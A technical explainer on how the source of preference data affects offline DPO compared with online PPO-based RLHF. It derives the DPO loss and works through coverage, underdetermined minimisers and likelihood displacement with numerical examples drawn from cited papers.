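# Behaviour-policy sensitivity in offline preference optimisation, compared with online PPO

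## Preference data, the policy that wrote it, and two ways to train on it

Many language models go through preference optimisation late in training. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the model writes new responses throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which a group at Stanford University introduced in 2023, instead uses a stored set of comparisons, often between responses that a different model wrote. Behaviour-policy sensitivity is how much the result of training depends on which model wrote those responses.

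In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the action is a whole response, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (the word fragments the model reads and writes), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

### One comparison and the four parties to it

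Suppose a Reddit user writes four paragraphs about a flatmate who is two months behind with the rent, and a model produces two summaries. One reads "Flatmate owes two months' rent, should I tell the landlord?" The other reads "I have lived with my flatmate for a year." A human reader prefers the first. The post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary make up a *preference pair*, written as (x, y_w, y_l), with w for the winner and l for the loser.

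*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, used data of this type, the Reddit TL;DR summarisation set, in one of its experiments. The data and training involved three models and a group of labellers. The *behaviour policy*, μ, is whatever wrote the responses, in this case a summariser that Stiennon and colleagues had trained earlier. The *labellers* were the people who compared the summaries for that team. The *reference policy*, π_ref, was a different summariser trained in a similar way. It stays frozen, and training penalises departures from it. The *current policy*, π_θ, starts as a copy of the reference policy, and training changes only its parameters, θ.

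These roles are easy to confuse because some of them coincide in the simplest case. Rafailov and colleagues outline DPO as a procedure that begins by sampling both responses from the reference policy, so μ and π_ref are the same model. They add that in practice people would rather reuse public datasets than generate and label their own. They did this themselves with Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which contains 170,000 dialogues that each end in two candidate replies. Nobody outside Anthropic knew which model had written the replies, so no matching reference policy was available. They therefore fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the chosen replies and used the result as π_ref, which reduces the mismatch between the unknown model and the reference but does not remove it.

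*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gave the behaviour policy its own symbol, μ, and public data have made that separation hard to do without. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 datasets, including human annotations, votes on web forums, and synthetic sets in which language models wrote the responses. The responses in a forum dataset come from many different people, so μ does not correspond to any single model and nobody can compute μ(y|x) for a given answer.

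*On-policy* data are responses drawn from the current policy or a very recent copy of it, and responses from any other source are *off-policy*. Training is *offline* if it uses only responses that existed beforehand, and *online* if it draws new ones from the current policy as it goes. The responses and labels in a *static preference dataset* do not change during training, so the data become off-policy as the policy changes. Even if μ, π_ref and the initial π_θ are all the same model, the pairs are on-policy only at the first gradient step, because training then moves the current policy away from the model that generated them.

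### A reward from comparisons, and PPO on that reward

Both methods need an assumption that links a comparison to a number. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and sets the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ at

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The predicted probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% for a lead of 1 and 95% for a lead of 3. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the rewards of all the responses to one prompt changes no prediction, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. The model also cannot represent cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that real preferences do contain them: people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison.

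The RLHF route fits the reward explicitly. A *reward model*, r_φ, is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers train it on a dataset D of preference pairs by minimising

L(r_φ) = −E over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of [ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ],

where E means the average. The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, sets out the recipe that most later work follows. Its team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that their labellers had written, a step known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then took the resulting model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and trained it to output a score. To collect comparisons faster they had labellers rank between four and nine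 responses at a time; a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

With a reward in hand, the remaining task is to choose a policy. The standard objective is expected reward minus a penalty for drift:

maximise over π_θ: E over x in D, y drawn from π_θ, of [ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The *KL divergence* in the second term measures how far one distribution has moved from another. For one prompt, it is the average of log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over responses drawn from π_θ. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the current policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy could stray from the distribution on which the reward model is accurate, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Straying from that distribution leads to *over-optimisation*,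 the point at which further training on a learned score lowers true quality.

Text is discrete, so one cannot simply differentiate this objective through the sampled words. The usual solution is to subtract the penalty from each response's score and to maximise the total,

r_φ(x, y) − β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

with PPO, which samples responses, scores them and updates the policy in limited steps. The prompts at this stage need no labels, because the reward model supplies the scores, so developers can add prompts for which no comparison exists. The price is computation. Ivison and colleagues list what PPO needs and DPO does without: a reward model, a second auxiliary network called a value model, and slow generation of text in the middle of training.

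### Three steps from the objective to the DPO loss

DPO begins from the same objective and avoids the reinforcement learning by solving it on paper.

The first step is to find the optimum. For a single prompt, the objective is the average over π of r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and the reward can then move inside the logarithm. What remains is

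minimise over π: KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x),

with π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x) and Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Z(x) is a normalising constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_r. This is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. For example, if the reference policy gives the only three possible responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the optimal probabilities with β = 1 are about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With β = 0.1, a much weaker penalty, the third response has a probability above 0.999.

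For a real language model this formula is of little direct use, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The second step is therefore to run it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

So a policy determines the reward for which it is optimal, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The computable part, β log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], is the *implicit reward* of the current policy. In the three-response example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus log Z(x) = 1.03.

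Third, substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears on both sides of the subtraction and cancels. The reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy:

L_DPO(π_θ) = −E over (x, y_w, y_l) in D of [ log σ( β log [ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log [ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) ].

Suppose that, for the two summaries discussed earlier, the reference policy gives the chosen one a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. At the start of training, the current policy is identical to the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss on the pair is log 2, or 0.69. Later in training, the current policy gives the chosen summary −39 and the rejected one −41. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are now 0.1 and −0.3, the model's implied probability that a labeller prefers the chosen summary is σ(0.4),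 or about 60%, and the loss has fallen to 0.51. DPO uses the current policy only to compute the probability of text already in the dataset, so the policy doesn't have to generate any text during training.

The gradient makes the mechanics plainer still. For each pair, a training step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket is a push towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight: σ(…) is one half at the start, approaches one when the implicit reward orders the pair wrongly by a wide margin, and approaches zero once it orders the pair rightly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

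Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss. IPO fits the difference between the two log-ratios to a fixed target of 1/(2β), whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as that difference grows.

Most papers print the DPO loss without the behaviour policy μ, because the dataset D already reflects it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write out the version for unlimited data, which averages over pairs of responses drawn from μ. The behaviour policy therefore determines which comparisons enter the loss and how often each one counts, while the labellers determine which response is preferred and the reference policy sets the zero of the implicit reward. The loss does not reweight pairs by how likely the current policy π_θ is to generate them, so a rejected answer that π_θ would produce once in a million attempts counts as much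 as one it produces regularly, provided that μ generated both equally often.

### New responses and fresh labels

The word "online" can refer to drawing new responses from the current policy or to collecting *fresh labels*, meaning new preference judgements on those responses. PPO in its common form does only the first. As *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes it, the developer fits the reward model to a fixed offline dataset, then uses it to score the policy's new responses without collecting new human judgements on them.

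PPO training can continue while people label new preference data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early account of training a reward model and then optimising against it with PPO, includes an "online data collection" variant in which people keep labelling additional samples during training and the researchers periodically retrain the reward model on them.

DPO can also run online. In each round of *iterative DPO*, the latest policy generates new responses, a judge compares them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The judge may be a person, but Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, point to versions that use a learned reward model. If developers fitted that reward model once, to a static dataset, each round adds new labels but no human judgements of the new responses.

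| Method | Who writes the responses that train the policy | Who judges them |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | The behaviour policy, before training | The original labellers, before training |
| PPO with a fixed reward model | The current policy, throughout training | A reward model fitted beforehand to the original labels |
| Iterative DPO | The latest policy, in each round | People, or a model in their place, in each round |

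The first and second rows differ in more than which policy generated the responses. PPO also has a separate reward model, a different loss and a KL penalty that it estimates on its own samples. If PPO beats offline DPO, any of these differences could be the reason, so the result alone does not show that on-policy responses were responsible. Iterative DPO is a useful comparison because it keeps the DPO loss but changes where the pairs come from.

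### The claim that the two routes have the same optimum

The derivation seems to imply that none of this should matter. Rafailov and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2023, writing that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms". Their argument concerns what a reward function can express. Two reward functions are equivalent if the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that can be written as β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] for some policy π. Therefore, if the networks are flexible enough, training a policy through its implicit reward excludes nothing that a separate reward model could have learned.

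Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues stated the conditions more exactly. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward model minimises its loss, then the same policy is optimal under the RLHF objective and the DPO loss. They also proved that this holds when human preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry, as long as some finite reward minimises the reward-model loss. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss after a change of variables, so the reward-model loss of any reward r equals the DPO loss of its optimal policy π_r. A reward that minimises the reward-model loss therefore yields a policy that minimises the DPO loss.

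This claim is about where training would end with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Two actual runs can finish in different places, as they did in the original experiments. On a film-review task where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when they gave PPO the true reward. They attributed this to DPO optimising the shared objective more efficiently. If they are right, a developer who already has a good set of comparisons has no reason to sample from the current policy.

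Song and colleagues observe that earlier authors treated the two families as equivalent because both start from the same offline preference dataset. The claim to test is that, given the same preference pairs, reference policy and β, DPO and reward-model reinforcement learning have the same optimum, and that neither gains an advantage from which policy produced the pairs. Whether this holds depends largely on *coverage*, meaning how well the behaviour policy's responses represent those that the trained policy may produce. Theorists measure coverage with ratios such as π(y|x)/μ(y|x), which become infinite for a response that the trained policy π can produce and the behaviour policy μ never does. The equality can fail when the dataset leaves such responses out, as Xu and colleagues showed with a three-response example.

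## What the DPO loss leaves undetermined

DPO trains on pairs of responses, so its data can determine only how likely one response should be relative to another. With enough pairs covering enough different responses, these relative probabilities determine the whole policy, regardless of which behaviour policy μ generated the responses. The choice of μ matters when μ never produces some responses, when there are few comparisons, or when the model cannot represent the best policy.

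### When the behaviour policy drops out

We consider a single prompt and an unlimited dataset of response pairs, with both responses in each pair sampled from the behaviour policy μ. Labellers prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability p*(y₁ ≻ y₂), and p_θ(y₁ ≻ y₂) is the corresponding probability under the current policy's implicit rewards.

The DPO loss is then an average over the pairs that μ produces:

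L(π_θ) = −Σ over y₁, y₂ of μ(y₁) μ(y₂) [ p*(y₁ ≻ y₂) log p_θ(y₁ ≻ y₂) + p*(y₂ ≻ y₁) log p_θ(y₂ ≻ y₁) ].

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the DPO loss with an explicit behaviour policy in an appendix and note that the original DPO paper did not consider where the responses came from.

For any one pair, the loss is smallest when p_θ equals p*. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward r*, this means that the implicit rewards of the two responses must differ by exactly as much as their true rewards do. The optimal policy π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r*/β), so the condition is the same as

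π_θ(y₁) / π_θ(y₂) = π*(y₁) / π*(y₂).

The behaviour policy μ appears in the loss only through the weight μ(y₁) μ(y₂). If μ gives every response some probability, every weight is positive and π* minimises all the terms at once. Changing the weights then changes the value of the loss but not its minimiser. The minimiser is unique because the probability ratios between all pairs of responses, together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, determine the policy. A μ that produces mostly poor answers therefore leads to the same π* as one that produces mostly good answers, provided both give every response some probability.

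### A response that the data never compare

If μ never produces some response, no term of the loss contains the trained policy's probability for that response. Xiong and colleagues show that a minimiser must match π*, up to a constant factor, on the responses that μ can produce, but can distribute its remaining probability over the others in any way. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the same result by construction. They show that rescaling any minimiser's probabilities on the covered responses by a common factor, and spreading the remaining probability over the uncovered ones in any way, gives another minimiser.

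A small example shows how large this gap can be. It has three possible responses, A, B and C, a uniform reference policy, and β = 1. The data compare only B with C, and B's true reward is higher by 1. DPO fixes π(B)/π(C) at e ≈ 2.718, but π(A) can be anything between 0 and 1. Even unlimited data would not constrain π(A), because every new comparison is again between B and C.

The optimal π(A) depends on A's true reward. If the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, the optimal π(A) is 0.665. If A's reward is −5 instead, the optimal π(A) is 0.002, even though the data are the same in both cases.

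A reward model fitted to these data is also underdetermined, but less severely. It learns to score B 1 point above C, say at 0.5 and −0.5. Its score for A is whatever the network outputs for a response it never trained on. If that score always lies between −2 and 2, the KL-regularised optimum that PPO seeks puts π(A) between 0.057 and 0.766.

| Policy | π(A) | π(B) | π(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
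| True optimum if A's reward is 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| True optimum if A's reward is −5 | 0.002 | 0.730 | 0.268 |
| One of many DPO minimisers | 0.900 | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| Optimum for a reward model that gives A −2 | 0.057 | 0.690 | 0.254 |
| Optimum for a reward model that gives A 2 | 0.766 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

The bounded reward model rules out the worst policies but can still be badly wrong. If A's true reward is −5, even the lowest value in the range for π(A) is about thirty times too high. The strength of the restriction also depends on β. With β = 0.1 and the same scores, π(A) can be anywhere from about 10⁻¹¹ to above 0.999999, so the bound hardly restricts it.

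Real preference data leave much more undetermined than this. A dataset like Anthropic's, with two candidate replies to each dialogue, has one comparison per prompt, so it determines at most one ratio among all the responses a language model could give. Everything else the model learns about that prompt comes from generalisation.

### Too few comparisons

With finite data, μ matters even for responses that it does produce. In the example, a labeller prefers B to C 73.1% of the time. If the dataset contains n comparisons and B wins k of them, the loss is smallest when the implicit reward gap is log [ k/(n − k) ], which gives

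π(B) / π(C) = [ k/(n − k) ]^(1/β).

With eight wins out of ten and β = 1, the estimated ratio is 4, but the correct ratio is 2.718. A smaller β magnifies the error. At β = 0.1, the estimate is over a million, but the correct ratio is about 22,000.

If B wins every comparison, the loss has no finite optimum and keeps falling as π(C) approaches zero. Ten wins out of ten has a probability of about 4%. When there is only one comparison, one response always has a perfect record. The weights μ(y₁) μ(y₂), which made no difference with unlimited data, now determine how many labels each pair gets. A pair that μ rarely produces has few labels, so its ratio is less reliable. A reward model fitted to the same labels gives the same estimates unless something limits its scores.

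Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) also show in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO training pushes the model away from the reference policy even on prompts where that policy was already ideal. The DPO loss depends on the current policy only through the difference between two log-ratios, which is zero when π_θ equals π_ref. For virtually any real set of labels, moving this difference away from zero lowers the loss. For a family of losses that includes DPO and IPO, they prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that a minimiser that improves on π_ref where it is weak must perform worse than π_ref where it is ideal. Their analysis draws the training pairs from π_ref, so starting with on-policy data does not avoid the problem.

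Part of this movement is not specific to DPO, because the KL-regularised objective also moves the policy away from π_ref wherever rewards differ. Scarce labels add movement even where rewards are equal. If B and C are equally good and the dataset holds a single comparison between them, the optimal ratio is 1, but the loss on that label keeps falling as the ratio grows.

### A policy class that does not contain the optimum

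A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't set the probability of each response independently. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when no setting of the parameters gives the optimal policy. Among the policies that the model can represent, DPO selects the one that minimises

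Σ over pairs (y, y′) of n(y, y′) KL( p*(y ≻ y′) ‖ p_θ(y ≻ y′) ),

where n(y, y′) is the number of comparisons between y and y′. If some representable policy matches every p*, the sum is zero at that policy whatever the counts. If none does, a closer fit on one pair costs a looser fit on another, and the counts decide which errors weigh most. The counts come from μ.

The example has three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the model has a single parameter θ, which makes the three probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The optimal policy would make both y₁ and y₂ more probable than y₃, but no value of θ does that.

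Suppose that nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. DPO fits y₁'s reward lead of 1 by setting θ = 1/β. With β = 1, the probabilities become 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245, so the probability of the best response, y₂, falls from a third to 0.090. The expected reward falls from 2 before training to 1.85. If the three pairs are instead equally common, θ is about −0.43, y₂ has the highest probability at 0.48, and the expected reward rises to 2.17. In both cases the labels follow the true rewards exactly, their number is unlimited, and every response appears in the data.

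Maximising the KL-regularised objective with the true rewards, over the same one-parameter family, gives θ close to −1 and y₂ a probability of about two-thirds. The resulting policy can never have a lower expected reward than the reference policy, because the reference policy belongs to the family and has zero KL penalty. The comparison assumes that the reward model has learned all three rewards correctly. A reward model is usually a language model too, so RLHF has this advantage only to the extent that the reward model is less constrained than the policy. Using one parameter for three responses is also a severe limit. The example proves that lopsided data can reverse a preference, but it does not show how often this happens in a large model.

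Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds auxiliary variables to the loss so that the fit can move towards the RLHF solution. They report that, on language-model tasks, AuxDPO agrees with held-out human preferences better than DPO does.

The labels can also be the part that does not fit. When people's preferences run in a circle, the minimiser is again a compromise that depends on how often each pair occurs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula for the DPO minimiser without assuming Bradley–Terry:

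π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) [ π_w(y) / π_l(y) ]^(1/β),

where π_w and π_l are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the data. Here the influence of the dataset is out in the open. The derivation, however, treats the chosen and rejected responses as independent draws, and in real pairs they often aren't. In the A, B and C data, knowing the chosen response tells you the rejected one, and the formula gives π(B)/π(C) = 7.39 where DPO's actual answer is 2.718. Circular preferences are in any case no special weakness of DPO, since a reward model minimises the same weighted loss.

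### Are PPO's solutions a subset of DPO's?

Xu and colleagues formalise the problem of uncovered responses in their Theorem 4.1. It states that any policy that can be obtained by fitting a reward model to a dataset and then perfectly maximising the KL-regularised objective also minimises the DPO loss on that dataset, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be obtained this way.

The change of variables behind DPO gives one half of the proof by showing that every policy ideal PPO can produce also minimises the DPO loss, even if that policy exploits errors in the reward model.

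Xu and colleagues give an example of a policy that minimises the DPO loss but that PPO cannot produce. There are three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The dataset holds one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂. If a policy gives y₁ probability a and y₂ probability b, its DPO loss is log [ 1 + (b/a)^β ], so any policy with b = 0 and a above zero minimises it. One such policy gives y₁ a probability of 0.1 and y₃ a probability of 0.9. PPO cannot produce this policy because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), which leaves y₃ at 0. PPO ends with all the probability on y₁.

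This difference between DPO and PPO depends on y₃ having a reference probability of exactly zero. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates scores and normalises them, so no response has a probability of exactly zero. If y₃ has a reference probability of one in a million, PPO can favour it too. To make y₃ nine times as likely as y₁, the reward model has to score it 15.3β higher, which is 1.53 when β = 0.1. An error of that size is ordinary for a response outside the reward model's training data.

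If the reference policy gives every response some probability and the reward model can output any number, the difference between the two sets disappears for policies that also give every response some probability. Each such DPO minimiser is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, and that reward minimises the reward-model loss. The methods therefore differ because of a limit on the reward model's output. Song and colleagues argue that this limit is realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. They prove that if rewards stay between −R′ and R′, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference is at most 2R′/β. For rewards between −2 and 2 and β = 0.1, this bound is 40. A policy that put all its probability on a response with a reference log-probability of −40, such as the chosen flatmate summary, would not exceed it.

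Song and colleagues also object that the counterexample includes a response that wins with certainty, which implies an infinite reward, and that it lets DPO's reward estimates be wrong by any amount. They give a version without these two features in which DPO can still fail, but it also relies on a response that has zero probability under the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues question whether DPO would output the policy in that version.

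### Which minimiser training finds

Even when the DPO loss has a bad minimiser, training may not reach it. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy and takes gradient steps, which makes it more likely to reach some minimisers than others.

In the A, B and C example, suppose the model stores a separate adjustable score for each response and applies a softmax. A DPO step on a comparison of B and C changes their scores by equal and opposite amounts and leaves A's score unchanged. Training ends with scores of 0, 0.5 and −0.5, so π(A) is 0.307. The loss allows any value of π(A) between 0 and 1, and gradient descent would settle on this one, near the starting point, whether A's true reward were 2 or −5. In Xu and colleagues' three-response example, the same kind of training would give their PPO answer, since y₃'s probability starts at zero and no gradient step changes it.

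The result also depends on the reference probabilities. If these are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 for A, B and C, the same training raises π(A) to 0.133. Training lowers the high probability of C, and the softmax redistributes the lost probability among the other responses, including A, which does not appear in the data.

Kim et al. and Pan et al. both prove that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of a response absent from the data unchanged. This is only approximately true for a softmax model, as the small shifts in π(A) show. A larger omission is in Kim et al.'s update formula, which includes only each response's own derivative. A neural network uses the same parameters for every response, so a step that trains one response will usually change the probabilities of many others.

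Xu and colleagues saw this in a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses. They trained small neural networks on a random dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses that it had not seen, but PPO kept their probabilities low, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty on the policy's own samples. The test is tiny, but it shows that ordinary training can move towards a bad minimiser even when the reference probability is well above zero.

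### Why chosen responses can become less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones, an effect known as *likelihood displacement*.

The loss permits this because it depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the flatmate example, training moved the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected summaries from −40 and −38 to −39 and −41. Log-probabilities of −45 and −47 would give the same loss, but the chosen summary would then be about 150 times less likely than before training, and the rejected summary's probability would have fallen by a larger factor.

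Whether training goes that way depends on how much the two responses have in common inside the model. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of their log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, so for a small step the changes are

- chosen response: proportional to ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l
- rejected response: proportional to g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Their product g_w·g_l measures how much a step that raises the probability of one response also raises that of the other. A small DPO step on the pair lowers both probabilities when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖² and smaller than ‖g_l‖². This can happen when the responses share much of their wording or meaning, so that lowering the probability of the rejected one also lowers that of the chosen one. If the model had a separate score for each response,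 a step on a single comparison would always raise the probability of the chosen one.

Kim and colleagues tested the role of this overlap. After one gradient step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely, the rejected one became less likely, and unrelated responses hardly changed in probability. A response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, though it was not in the data. After a step on a dataset of many pairs, many of the chosen responses became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this drop partly to semantic correlation between responses, which causes the update for one pair to interfere with the update for another.

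They also identify a way for a response to lose probability without overlap. Leaving shared parameters aside, a response's probability rises if it beats its opponents in the dataset more often than the current policy implies, and falls if it beats them less often. The implied win rate is 50% at the start of training, so a mediocre answer will at first become more likely if μ supplied mostly weak opponents and less likely if μ supplied mostly strong ones, even when both datasets would eventually lead to the same policy.

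Probabilities sum to one, so any probability that the chosen and rejected responses together lose must go to other responses. The DPO loss does not specify which ones; that depends on the reference policy and on how the model generalises. An example by Song and colleagues shows that the outcome can be good. It describes each of three responses by two features: y₁ is [1, 0], y₂ is [½, ½] and y₃ is [0, 1]. The policy's scores are weighted sums of these features, the reference policy is uniform, and the data compare only y₁ with y₂.

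Suppose that the true reward weights are [1, 10], which makes the rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights as [10, 1], but its conclusion that y₃ is the best response and gains probability requires the reverse order.) From comparisons of y₁ and y₂, DPO learns that moving half a unit from the first feature to the second is worth 4.5. Moving from y₂ to y₃ makes the same change, so the model also rates y₃ 4.5 above y₂. With β = 1, the probability of y₂, the better response in the data, falls from 0.333 to 0.011. The probability of y₁ falls to 0.0001, and that of y₃, which was not in the comparisons, rises to 0.989. This is the correct optimum. The model has learned to produce an excellent response from data that contained none, and the fall in the probability of the chosen responses was part of the improvement.

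Song and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The 10,000 preference pairs covered 50 of the responses and excluded the best one. Under both DPO and an online method with a learned reward model, the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell while that of the best response rose. They then ran a version with 500 responses, half of them covered by the data, and no shared features, so learning about one response gave no information about another. The average probability of the uncovered half still rose under DPO, but nothing directed the increase towards the good responses.

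Shared features can also lead DPO to give a bad response a high probability. Let y₁ be a rambling summary, y₂ a concise one and y₃ one so short that it leaves out the point. The features might record length. People prefer the concise summary to the rambling one, so the comparisons of y₁ and y₂ would be the same as before. DPO would again give y₃ a probability of 0.989, even though y₃ is now the worst of the three. A reward model built on the same features would make the same mistake, and PPO would receive a high score when it sampled y₃ during training.

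## How much coverage DPO and online methods need

Shared features let a model judge responses that are missing from its data, sometimes rightly and sometimes not. To prove that a method will find a good policy, theorists therefore need an assumption about how well the data represent the responses that matter. Coverage is that assumption in numerical form. For a policy π and a behaviour policy μ, the simplest version is the largest ratio of their probabilities:

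C = max over x, y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x).

A small C means good coverage, and the smallest possible value is 1, when the two policies are identical. Suppose μ gives three responses probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training produces a policy π with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. The ratios are 0.29, 1.03 and 50, so C is 50.

This number limits how much an error can grow between the data and the trained policy's own output. If a reward estimate is exact for the first two responses and off by 1 for the third, its mean squared error is only 0.01 on responses from μ but 0.50 on responses from π, fifty times as large.

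The ratio of π's probability to μ's for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If π gives each of the 50 tokens in a summary 1.2 times the probability that μ does, the ratio for the whole summary is 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues compare DPO with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, under two coverage conditions. They assume that the reference policy generated the data, so μ equals π_ref and all their ratios have π_ref in the denominator.

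*Global coverage* requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to be at most C_glo for every policy π. These include the policy that always gives the response with the lowest reference probability, so C_glo is 1 divided by that probability. If π_ref has the probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, then C_glo is 100. For a language model, C_glo is finite but enormous, since a single response with a reference log-probability of −40 puts it above 10¹⁷. Xiong and colleagues had similarly objected that standard RLHF and DPO are guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only if the dataset uniformly covers the whole space of prompts and responses, which grows exponentially with the length of the response.

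*Local coverage* requires the same inequality only for policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is below some limit. Its constant, C_loc, is never larger than C_glo. In the three-response example, C_loc depends on the limit as follows.

| Limit on the KL divergence | Highest probability a policy can give the third response | C_loc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 58 |
| 4.61 or more | 1 | 100 |

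Let J(π) be the KL-regularised objective computed with the true reward r*, and let ε be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from π_ref. For DPO, the learned reward is the implicit reward. Song and colleagues prove two upper bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum:

- DPO under global coverage: J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O( C_glo √ε )
- reward-model reinforcement learning under local coverage: J(π*) − J(π_RLHF) = O( C_loc √ε )

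The O notation leaves out constant factors. With ε = 0.0001, a coverage constant of 100 gives a bound of order 1, and a coverage constant of 22 gives one of order 0.22. The second bound assumes that learned rewards stay between −R′ and R′, and its KL limit is 2R′/β.

They also prove that if global coverage fails, a policy can fit the data to within ε under DPO and still have J = −∞. The same is true of IPO, the squared-error variant, even for a policy that minimises the IPO loss exactly.

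### From reward errors to a worse policy

The two upper bounds share a proof. Let r̂ be the learned reward and π̂ the policy that is optimal for it. By definition, π* cannot do better than π̂ on the objective computed with r̂. Adding and subtracting that objective makes the KL penalties cancel, and what remains is

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E over y from π* of [ r*(y) − r̂(y) ] + E over y from π̂ of [ r̂(y) − r*(y) ].

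The first term is how much r̂ underestimates the reward of the optimal policy's responses, and the second is how much it overestimates the reward of the trained policy's responses. Both terms are averages over responses that may be rare in the data, whereas ε measures errors on responses from π_ref. The coverage constant limits how large these averages can be for a given ε, which is why C√ε appears in the bound.

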